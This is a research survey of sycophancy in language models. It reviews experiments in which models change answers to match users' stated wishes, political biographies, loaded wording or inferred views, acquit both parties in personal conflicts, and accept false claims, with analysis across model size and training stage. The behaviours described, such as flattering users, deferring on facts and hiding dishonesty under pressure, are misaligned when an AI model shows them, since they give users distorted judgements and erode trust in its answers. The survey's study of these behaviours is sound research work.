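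Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested the effect of mentioning a wrong answer by having the user describe it without using its letter or any of its content words. For example, the user said they believed the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of "hydrogen". Descriptions like this still moved Llama 3.1 8B from correct answers to the ones described, so the model can flip even when the user doesn't repeat the answer's words. However, a description may sound better informed than a letter, which would make it slightly stronger evidence.

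### What remains after mention and evidence

Llama changed its answer about as often when users expressed a wish for another answer as when they expressed a belief in it. The two effects were therefore probably similar in size, and merely mentioning an answer seems to have too small an effect to account for most of either. A bribe is no evidence for the answer it names, yet bribes changed about twice as many answers as very unsure endorsements did. A strict context-weighting account can explain these changes only through mention and evidence, so it fails for these models unless a direct control shows that mention has a much larger effect than these estimates suggest.

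The extra push need not come from deference to the user's judgement, because a wish contains no judgement. Like a bribe, it shows only that someone wants a particular answer. Models learn to do what users ask, and a model that treats "I'd be pleased if you said B" as a request is applying that training where it shouldn't. This tendency to satisfy the user fits the social-deference account in a broad sense, but it may have little to do with how much the model trusts the user about Poland.

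Changing whose wish the prompt expresses would help separate these possibilities. If "My brother would be pleased if you said B" swayed models as much as the user's own wish, they would be responding to any preference expressed in the prompt. If only the user's wish swayed them, the user's role would matter even when the user makes no claim for the model to weigh. The test should include recent models, because the evidence on wishes comes from two small models released in 2024. The audience experiment used frontier models from 2026, which may not give way to wishes at the same rate.

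## Tailoring opinions to the user where no fact is in dispute

A model that tailors its answer about taxes to a user who wants them lowered doesn't override any learned fact, because the user's preference is not a factual claim. There is therefore no knowledge conflict, as there could be if the user wanted the answer to a science question to be option B and B were false.

Part of the earlier arithmetic still works. A model usually has a default answer, which it gives when nothing in the prompt describes the user, and its preference for that answer can be put in log-odds. Suppose a model favours higher taxes by 1 and a short biography moves it by 2 towards the user's side (the numbers are invented). It then answers "higher" 95% of the time to a socialist and 27% of the time to a conservative. But the arithmetic no longer shows how far the model ought to move. Bayes' theorem needs the source's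 accuracy, such as a textbook being right about chemistry 90% of the time, and nobody can state a conservative's accuracy on the proper level of tax. The context-weighting account can therefore be used to describe the movement, but it provides no basis for judging it too large.

### The first biography tests

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) ran the test that much later work builds on. They had a language model write short first-person introductions for invented users, and put each one before a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. They counted how often the tested model chose the answer that matched the user's views. On a two-option question, a model that ignored the introduction would match about half the time. Anthropic's largest model in the study, with 52 billion parameters,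 matched more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and research questions, and smaller models matched less often.

These rates come from 2022 models and are out of date. The matching rate also doesn't show how much the introduction changed a model's answers, because it doesn't measure what the model would have answered without one.

Perez and colleagues found that base models and models after preference training agreed with users at similar rates. They thought this unsurprising, since people on internet forums often talk to others who share their views. But OpenAI's base models agreed with users only slightly more than half the time when the research questions were rerun on them, so the evidence on base models conflicts.

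### Three readings

A biography could change an answer for at least three reasons.

On the request reading, the model infers from the biography what kind of answer the user wants. Someone who mentions being a vegetarian before asking for a restaurant expects the answer to reflect that, and a model may treat "I am a conservative" the same way.

On the prediction reading, the model continues the text to fit the speaker, as a base model would. In ordinary text, when someone introduces themselves as conservative, the opinions that follow tend to be conservative, whether that person or someone else states them.

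On the approval reading, the model has learned from preference training that people reward agreement, so it gives the answer the user will like.

| Reading | Base models | A biography of someone other than the user | Questions on which the model has a firm default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Weak tailoring, because most request-following comes from later training | Little effect, unless the user asks on that person's behalf | The default returns if the user asks for an answer not fitted to them |
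| Prediction | Tailoring about as strong as in assistants | A clear effect, because the description still sets the scene | A similar shift in log-odds, so fewer reversals |
| Approval | Little or no tailoring | No effect | The default returns when the user cannot see the reply |

Only the approval reading involves social deference, in the sense of seeking the user's approval. The other two readings require only a general use of context, although here the context provides information about the user rather than the world. More than one reading may be true of the same model.

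### Labels, opinions and loaded words

Recent models still tailor their answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models invented biographies followed by questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The 2,700 biographies varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. GPT-6 Luna, released in 2026, had a gap of 0.68.

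Race, gender, age and education made very little difference. The approval and request readings explain this easily, since a person's age does not indicate which answer they want. The prediction reading can explain it too, because age and race are only loosely related to political views, and a good predictor gains little from them once the biography includes the user's ideology.

Models also changed their answers when the prompt contained no biography. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote two versions of each question, each using the terms one side prefers, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The change in wording reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1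 Flash-Lite in at most 0.9%.

The prediction reading fits these reversals well, because each term appears in training text mostly alongside the arguments of the people who use it. But the reversals do not settle the question, since a loaded term also reveals which side the user is on, and a model seeking approval could use that. The terms also differ somewhat in meaning.

Comparing the effect of the user's group with the effect of the user's own words separates the readings better. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items that contained evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts described the user as a member of a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", without giving an opinion. Others gave a first-person opinion without naming a group. Three language models rated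 each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The table shows the difference in ratings between replies to right-leaning and left-leaning prompts for three of the models.

| Model | Group label only | Stated opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi moved strongly towards the views typical of the user's group, but away from an opinion the user stated. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to group labels tended to respond least to stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). The exact ranking is uncertain with so few models, but a single tendency to please users should have produced a positive correlation.

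Kimi's behaviour is especially hard to explain as approval-seeking. When a user labelled as a Committed Conservative argued for the left, Kimi's reply still moved to the right by 6.9 points, and GPT-OSS 120B's by 6.8. A model seeking approval would do better to follow the user's stated opinion, which shows directly what would please them, than to guess from the label. The shift looks more like the result of writing the kind of text that goes with the label.

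The request reading could also explain the tailoring. The prompt told the model that it was preparing an analysis for a user with the background described, and a model could take this as an instruction to write for that background. Llama and Mistral responded mainly to the stated opinion, which fits the approval reading. But the opinions also argued from the news item, so they gave the models reasons as well as a preference. Different models may therefore tailor their answers for different reasons.

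### Does a firm default protect a model?

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona through the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The persona had a large effect on where a reply fell between left and right, accounting for 24.9% of the variance in the scores in DeepSeek V3.1. But it explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's label or opinion moved the reply. The user's influence therefore seems to simply add to the model's starting preference, as the prediction reading expects. However, a persona assigned for one conversation may be less firm than a default from training.

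How far a prompt moves a model's answers may depend on the model's default from training. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, terms and premises that favoured one side, generally the liberal one, moved answers by an average of 0.74 points from the survey baseline, while those that favoured the other side moved them by only 0.23. If the shift did not depend on the default, the two figures should be closer. The researchers suggest that models may respond differently to signals that agree with their default, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

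None of these experiments compared prompts requesting the model's own answer with prompts requesting an answer suited to the user. That comparison would directly test whether the model treats the user's biography as part of the request. It does if adding "Ignore my politics and give the answer you would give anyone" restores the default answer. If the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives remains, the biography is affecting the answer in some other way.

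### Views that the model has to infer

Few people introduce themselves with a political biography, so Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took the questions they would normally ask a chatbot to one running GPT-4.1 Mini. They made 90 queries each on average. Jain and colleagues then gave these conversations to several models as context for new questions, and measured two things:

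- agreement sycophancy, in which a reply protects the user's good opinion of themselves by being too agreeable or flattering
- perspective sycophancy, in which a reply reflects the user's viewpoint too closely

In the test of perspective sycophancy, the models explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each participant saw two explanations per topic, one written with their conversations as context and one without, and rated how similar each was to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the conversations did not significantly change the average rating for either Claude Sonnet 4 (0.18 points higher) or GPT-4.1 Mini (0.04 points lower).

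The result changed when Jain and colleagues accounted for how well each model could infer the participant's politics. They asked the models to describe each participant's views and had the participant rate the description. Participants rated it at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude. When the description was rated very accurate, Claude's explanations were about 0.4 points closer to the participant's views than when it declined to guess. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the difference was about 0.24 points.

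So a model mirrored a user's views only when it could infer them from the conversation, although the user had not stated an opinion on the policy in question. All three readings allow this, because each needs some information about the user. The result mainly shows that tailoring doesn't require an explicit biography. Part of the association may also come from the participants, because the same people rated both the descriptions and the explanations. Participants who gave high ratings to everything could have strengthened the link, since the regression had no separate term for how those who found the descriptions accurate rated the explanations written without context.

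Agreement sycophancy followed a different pattern. Jain and colleagues adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had blamed the writer in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate without context and the percentage-point change when the model received either the conversations or a memory profile. The memory profile is a short summary of the user drawn from the conversations.

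| Model | No context | With the user's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

A memory profile contains less information than the conversations it summarises, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user. That favours the request reading, since a model told to personalise its advice may interpret this as an instruction to side with the user.

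Unrelated conversations also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Jain and colleagues assembled these conversations from a public set of chatbot exchanges with no details about the participants, so the models could not have been tailoring their replies to a particular person. Perhaps a long record of an assistant being helpful makes another agreeable reply more likely, which would be a case of predicting text. Llama's figure is less reliable than the others because over half of these conversations made it produce nonsense, and the researchers had to exclude them.

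How well a model understood the participant's personality made no significant difference to whether it agreed with them. Models therefore relied on information about users to mirror their politics, but not to clear them of blame.

### Taking both sides of a quarrel

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, takes much of its material from the same Reddit forum. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others, and defines social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. A model may do this by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance, or accepting the user's framing. The study compared replies from 11 models with human replies, mostly from online forums, on general requests for advice and on posts whose writers the Reddit forum had judged to be at fault. On average,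 the models preserved the user's face 45 percentage points more often than the humans did.

The table gives the rates on general requests for advice.

| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

Because forum members can be harsher than other people, such a gap does not show that the models are wrong. A model's verdict may also differ from the forum's for reasons other than deference. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a test that does not depend on the forum's moral standards. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the writer and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. They asked the models for a one-word verdict on each version. The models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet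 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation in the benchmark, because favouring two opposed users requires inconsistent moral judgements. But a model could also reach the same figure by clearing 70% of all narrators, regardless of who they were or what they had done, since it would then clear both sides in about 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7).

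Such a model would be lenient without deferring to the user. To tell leniency from deference, we need to know how models respond when the narrator is not the user. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person to try to reduce sycophancy. The table shows how often three models cleared or validated both sides.

| Model | Cleared both, first person | Cleared both, third person | Validated both, first person | Validated both, third person |
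|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |

Validation fell sharply when the story was about somebody else, which is partly to be expected because there was nobody to comfort, but the verdicts hardly changed. Most of the double acquittals in these three models therefore don't depend on the user being one of the parties, so the approval reading cannot explain them.

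The way the stories are told probably explains more. Each version puts its own side in a favourable light, and changing "I" to "she" doesn't alter the rest of the story. A model that believes each version will clear both parties. It then trusts a one-sided description too much, which is closer to over-weighting the context than to flattery. A careful person who read only one version might sometimes make the same mistake.

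Newer models have been closer to even-handed in a related test. Isley and colleagues presented forum stories both from the user's perspective and in a neutral third-person form, and scored the difference in the blame that a model assigned:

deference score = share blamed more in the third person + ½ × share blamed equally

A score of 0.5 means that the user's perspective made no difference on average. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means that the share of cases in which it was easier on the user was 12 percentage points larger than the share in which it was harder. An average of 0.5 could also result from shifts in both directions that cancel out. The test covers only blame in personal conflicts, so these models might still adapt to a user's politics, as other recent models do.

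### How much is left for approval?

Preference data do favor replies that please the user, but only slightly. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to requests for advice in three public datasets. The preferred replies validated the user in 38% of cases and the rejected ones in 33%. Replies that accepted the user's framing had no significant advantage. Training can amplify a small difference, so this one is a plausible source of models' warmth and reassurance. The data give weaker support to the idea that training taught models to accept users' framing, which they did in 88% of requests for advice.

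Biographies of third parties would better test whether models seek approval, but Macmillan-Scott and colleagues and Fu and colleagues assigned biographies only to the user or the model itself. The nearest evidence comes from studies of stated views. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed less with a third person's belief than with the user's on exam questions. Atwell and colleagues also found an extra shift towards the user on moral and cultural judgements, where no answer was certain. That extra shift counts against the idea that a description in the prompt has the same effect whoever it describes. But it could come from a request, a pattern in pretraining text or a learned habit of deference, so it does not establish that models seek approval.

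The audience test by Shapira and colleagues doesn't settle the matter for opinions either, because all its questions had correct answers. A model has more freedom to please the user on taxes than on chemistry, because no opinion about taxes is a factual mistake. The same researchers found no clear sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with moral validation, so a result about facts may not carry over to opinions.

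### When tailoring is legitimate

Tailoring is a fault only when the user's preferences should not affect the answer. They should affect a restaurant recommendation, and they may reasonably affect which examples a model uses to explain a tax policy. A conservative who asks how a carbon tax fits with conservative principles is asking for an answer from that standpoint. Tailoring becomes a problem when users want an independent judgement or a neutral account and don't know that the answer has been fitted to them. Jain and colleagues, for example, asked the models to explain a policy without asking them to fit the explanation to the participant.

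Isley and colleagues distinguish engaging with a view from adopting it. They use "receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to consider the other person's perspective, for example by acknowledging it, finding points of agreement or hedging. A receptive reply can still disagree, as in their example of the flawed poem, whereas deference changes the judgement.

Common measures of social sycophancy mix the manner of a reply with its substance. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite human forum comments to make them more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewrites scored as considerably more sycophantic on validation, indirectness, framing and positivity. Some of the 45-point gap between models and humans may therefore reflect how the replies are worded, not the judgments they give.

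Isley and colleagues then asked 200 people to compare original replies with receptive versions that reached the same conclusion. Participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. This preference was slightly stronger among people who thought the user was in the wrong, so sympathy with the user does not explain it. Model-written replies were already more receptive, and their receptive versions gained only 0.13 points.

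People also prefer replies that change the substance in their favour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the affirming model were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Preference training on such ratings would reward courtesy and deference together, because users like both.

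Receptiveness and deference are also hard to separate with instructions. When Isley and colleagues told models to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5's deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. Deference rose much less when the model first wrote its reply, then used a separate tool to make the wording more receptive while keeping the original judgement. Receptiveness still increased substantially, but the deference scores were only 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini.

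## Comparisons across model sizes

Larger models usually know more facts and make better use of their prompts, so comparing small and large models can test whether over-compliance has one cause. If a single process determines how much weight a model gives to false documents and to users' mistaken claims, the influence of both should grow or shrink together as models get larger. The two could follow different trends if deference to users has its own cause.

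Most studies of model size report flip rates, which can be misleading here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a truth margin of 1 for "Warsaw" over "London" and a large model has a margin of 3. In both models, a user's guess has a push of 2 and a false encyclopedia passage has a push of 4.

| Model | Truth margin | Log-odds after the guess | Log-odds after the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
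| Small | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Large | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The large model resists the user but still follows the passage. Neither push changed with size, even though sycophancy seems to have vanished while trust in false documents stayed the same. Different trends in flip rates are therefore compatible with a single process. It would also be a mistake to infer a single process from similar trends, because a growing truth margin lowers both flip rates even if the two pushes have unrelated causes.

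Even if a single process determines how models weigh claims in the prompt, the effects of different claims can diverge as models get larger. A large model may be better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones, and would then give a textbook more weight and a guess less. A fair test therefore needs to compare claims with equal support and measure their effects in log-odds.

### Early reports that size makes things worse

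In the biography tests by Perez and colleagues, Anthropic's largest model matched users' views more often than its smaller models did. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion-parameter model. When they removed the user's opinion, the models had no preference for the answers that would have matched it.

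Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for larger models to be more sycophantic, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. A small model that can't connect the user's biography to an option will match the user's opinion only by chance, however strongly it tends to agree. Part of the rise in sycophancy with model size may therefore reflect better reading comprehension.

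OpenAI's base models did not become more sycophantic with size. In the blog post *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist reports that davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time. A small change to the end of the prompt raised this only to 56.7%. Sycophancy therefore does not grow with size in every family of base models, even on questions of opinion.

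To test facts, Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and gave them to Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. When the user stated no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to accept it, so greater size gave little protection. Near-perfect accuracy without a stated opinion shows only that the truth margin was positive for almost every sum, and the margins may have been small. The prompt also asked for the model's "opinion" of the claim, which may have made the arithmetic seem like a matter of taste.

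In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and another group of colleagues ran a test that involved no user. They gave models 16 examples of each label in simple tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but swapped the labels so that favourable reviews were marked "negative". The models then labelled new examples. Scored against the original labels, text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, was 90.3% accurate after ordinary examples and 22.5% accurate after swapped ones, so it had mostly adopted the new meanings. Small models' accuracy barely changed, while that of GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not below it. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) explains small models' failure by treating label words as anchors, whose meanings from pretraining are too strong for a few examples to replace.

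In PaLM, agreement with users and adoption of swapped labels both increased with size, as we would expect if a single process caused both. But adopting the swapped labels is hardly over-compliance, because thirty-two consistent examples are strong evidence that the task uses the words in an unusual way. Larger models also learned better from examples labelled "foo" and "bar", which don't contradict anything the models learned in training. The swapped-label trend may therefore show only that larger models learn more from examples, not that they rely less on their own knowledge.

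Instruction tuning also had opposite effects on the two behaviours. Flan-PaLM agreed with users more often than PaLM did, by 26.0% at the smallest size, but it was worse at adopting swapped labels, and its accuracy never fell below the level of guessing. If tuning had increased the weight of context in general, both behaviours should have increased. The study of swapped labels concludes that tuning strengthened the models' reliance on what the labels normally mean, which could reconcile the two results. The examples would have had to overcome this stronger reliance, whereas the opinion questions had no true answer for the model to rely on.

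### False statements and random words

Rates of agreement cannot separate the margin from the push, but the scores behind a model's answers can. *Better and Worse with Scale* used these scores to measure contextual entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT base models, with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. It fitted a power law to the results:

E = aN^b

Here E is the rise in a word's score after the word appears in the context, N is the number of parameters, and a sets the overall level. The exponent b describes how E changes with model size. If b is −0.33, doubling a model's size reduces E by about 20%, and if b is +0.22, doubling increases E by about 16%.

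| Context before a question about Germany's capital | Exponent b | Rise at 111M | Rise at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement ("The capital of Germany is Munich") | −0.33 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related fact ("The capital of France is Paris") | −0.14 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant fact ("Dolphins are mammals") | +0.09 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word ("Telescope") | +0.22 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The exponents had the same signs in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters (−0.26 for false statements and +0.16 for random words). *Better and Worse with Scale* attributes the difference between false statements and random words to two tendencies that both strengthen with model size, copying whatever appeared in the context and filtering out claims that conflict with stored knowledge. Filtering can apply to "The capital of Germany is Munich" but not to "Telescope", which makes no claim. The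 study measured only outputs, so it cannot show that the model contains two separate mechanisms.

These are also small base models by current standards, and the power law may not extend far beyond them. In Cerebras-GPT, the effect for false statements fell to 2.46 by 2.7 billion parameters, then stayed about level up to 13 billion.

A rise in the score for "Telescope" matters only if it could lead the model to choose "Telescope" over the correct answer. The average truth margin and push, taken from the same measurements, show whether it could.

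| Model | Context | Truth margin | Push | Log-odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | False statement | 0.97 | 6.50 | −5.53 |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | False statement | 2.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Pythia 410M | False statement | 3.06 | 2.16 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B | False statement | 4.90 | 0.77 | 4.14 |
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | Random word | 6.27 | 0.73 | 5.54 |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | Random word | 10.42 | 2.18 | 8.24 |
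| Pythia 410M | Random word | 8.49 | 1.44 | 7.05 |
| Pythia 12B | Random word | 11.28 | 2.13 | 9.15 |

In Cerebras-GPT, the push from a random word tripled between the smallest and largest models, but the truth margin grew by more, so the correct answer was further ahead of the random word in the largest model. Both Cerebras-GPT and Pythia resisted false statements better at larger sizes, but for different reasons. The smaller push accounts for most of the improvement in Cerebras-GPT, whereas the larger margin contributed slightly more in Pythia.

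### How much depends on knowledge and wording

The study of 31 models by Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models gave the learned answer more often after a one-line false statement. Across all the models and kinds of fact, the rank correlation between size and the share of learned answers was 0.53. Some of this is because larger models know more facts. Without a false statement, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%. The correlation with size was about 0.8 for company founders and book authors, which many small models had never learned, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most models knew.

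The trend also differed between model families. It was strongest in the Qwen3 base models, while larger Pythia models kept learned answers about company headquarters less often than smaller ones. In the Qwen3 models with further training, size was only weakly related to keeping the right capital (0.14).

Wording had a greater effect in larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for a capital after the false statement. Changing the wording moved the share of learned answers by up to 22.6 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by up to 89.8 in the largest. A size trend measured with only one wording may therefore disappear or reverse with another.

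Two results for Pythia 12B appear to conflict. The model gave false answers 81% of the time in the main test by Fouilhé and colleagues, but in *Better and Worse with Scale* its average preference after a false statement still favoured the truth by a wide margin. The different test formats may explain this. The first study had the model answer a question, whereas the second had it finish a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The two studies also used different sets of facts.

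### Margin and push in 56 models

De Marez and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of size on margin from its effect on push. They tested 56 models from six open families, ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. To exclude guesses, they kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in free text at least once in 20 attempts, and on which it preferred the true option before any pressure. They then compared the smallest and largest models in each family on the questions kept for both.

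The table gives the median change in log-odds from the smallest model to the largest. A positive figure in the second row means a smaller push. The third row differs a little from the sum of the first two because medians don't add up exactly.

| Change from smallest to largest model | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Effect of the change in push | −0.85 | +1.44 |
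| Preference for the truth under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

Consider one item on which a small model prefers "Warsaw" by 2 and the user's claim has a push of 3. These starting values are invented, and the changes are the medians from the table:

small model: 2 − 3 = −1

large base model: (2 + 2.88) − (3 + 0.85) = 1.03

large instruction-tuned model: (2 + 7.68) − (3 − 1.44) = 8.12

The small model now gives "Warsaw" a probability of 27%. The large base model gives it 74%, although the user's claim moved it further than it moved the small model. The large tuned model gives "Warsaw" a probability of almost 100%, and about five-sixths of its improvement comes from the larger margin. If the push from the user's claim had not shrunk, the model would still have ended at 6.68.

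Push may increase with size among base models partly because the larger models' log-probabilities are more spread out. The table uses raw log-odds, whereas De Marez and colleagues corrected for spread when they compared base and tuned models. If the larger tuned models' log-probabilities are also more spread out, the same correction would make the decrease in their push larger.

The larger base model ended with a stronger preference for the truth on 81.0% of the paired observations, but flip rates in base models had no clear relation to size. Only items near the point of indecision can flip, so even a large gain on the other items leaves the rate unchanged. In tuned models, flip rates fell with size, including within each quarter of the items when ranked by truth margin. But items were ranked separately for each model, so a large model's least certain quarter could still have had higher margins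 than a small model's.

### When instruction tuning helps

Size also affected whether instruction tuning made a model more or less resistant. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models of the same family and size, using the flip rate under whichever statement caused the most flips. The tuned model was more resistant in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B.

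Tuning helped reliably only in models above about 7 billion parameters, which is the median size of the pairs. Behaviour did not change suddenly at that size. Where tuning made smaller models less resistant, the worst flip rate rose by a median of about 42 percentage points, though this estimate rests on only five pairs. In the other small pairs, the worst flip rate fell by a median of 9 points.

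Across all sizes, tuning raised the truth margin by a median of 10.75 in log-odds and increased the push by 2.67. The tuned models' margins were also 3.9 times as spread out. When De Marez and colleagues divided by this spread, the difference in push was indistinguishable from zero, but the gain in margin remained large. Tuned models therefore resisted better mainly because they started more certain. The smallest tuned models, with 2 billion parameters or fewer, gained less certainty and were easier to push, even after the correction for spread.

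Tuning reduced flips by 9.1 percentage points when the user stated a false belief and by 6.3 points when the statement appealed to an expert, another person or a majority. If tuning mainly taught these models to defer to users, it should have reduced flips least when users stated their own beliefs.

The most useful result for testing whether a single process is at work is that the ranking of speakers and inducements was stable across models. The broad order, with experts near the top and very unsure users at the bottom, held in 52 of the 56 models. If a separate tendency to please users grew or faded quickly with size, the user's statements should have moved up or down in this order. A smaller change could go unnoticed, because the gap between an expert and a user can widen or narrow considerably without changing the order.

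### Why studies of size disagree

Results from other studies of model size also differ. De Marez and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cite one comparison of 22 models in which larger members of a family resisted false expert claims better, and another in which larger Llama 2 chat models were more easily influenced by explanations for an answer. A third found no clear trend. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models held their position through more turns of disagreement and changed it less often.

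Much of the disagreement makes sense if larger models both know more and are better at extracting information from the prompt. Opinion questions have no learned fact for a model to become more certain of, so the improvement in using the prompt is more visible, and larger models match the user's view more often. An explanation for a wrong answer may also have more effect on a model that can follow it. When the prompt only misstates a capital, the model can infer little from it, and larger models benefit from knowing the right answer more firmly.

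Better use of the prompt cannot explain every result. It should also have made OpenAI's larger base models match users' opinions more often than the smaller ones, but this did not happen, though these models may have had no tendency to agree in the first place. Flan-PaLM accepted obviously wrong sums at every size, even though the larger versions could clearly recognize the errors. In these cases, differences in training seem to matter as much as size.

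The effect of random words in the prompt follows its own trend across model sizes, because copying a word requires neither knowledge nor understanding. This effect grows in larger base models, which is evidence that the mention of a word and the model's acceptance of a claim influence the answer partly separately. None of these prompts included a user with an opinion, so the result is not evidence about the influence of users.

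### Frontier models

None of the measurements of margin and push above comes from a frontier model. Fouilhé and colleagues left out closed models because they needed access to answer probabilities, and they limited the size of the open ones for practical reasons. The largest models De Marez and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters. PaLM had 540 billion, but it dates from 2022 and was trained very differently from current assistants.

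Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, and two models from the same company can differ in training as well as size. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison of speakers, Claude Opus 5, presumably the larger model, followed both users and credible sources much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did. We would expect this if a single process produced both behaviors, but a larger truth margin or a change in training could also have lowered both rates.

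Accuracy and resistance to pressure do not always improve together in frontier models either. De Marez and colleagues cite MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. Across thirty frontier models, accuracy increased with scale but honesty did not. MASK includes incentives to deceive, so this result may not apply when a user is simply mistaken.

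A decisive comparison would present the same false claim in a document, as a third party's statement and as the user's own statement to several sizes of one model trained in the same way. Li and colleagues came fairly close by testing matched statements from users and documents in 27 models, but they based their ratio of the two influences on correct statements.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) use a design that would suit a comparison across model sizes. They vary the speaker, include a control that mentions an option without endorsing it, and compare statements on items with similar truth margins. But they chose their 13 models to compare stages of training, so all of them have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

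## Comparisons across stages of training

If models agree with users because training taught them to seek approval, preference training should increase the push from a user's claim more than the push from the same claim in a document. On the context-weighting account, the two pushes should rise or fall together. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training can test these predictions. But as with model size, a change in the flip rate may come from a change in the truth margin rather than in the push.

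Most of these studies also compare a base model with the finished assistant, which has usually gone through both supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example replies, and preference training. Any difference between the two therefore reflects the whole training process, not preference training alone. Of the six model families that De Marez and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 includes a version from every stage at the same size.

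### How preference training can reward agreement

In the usual form of preference training, developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

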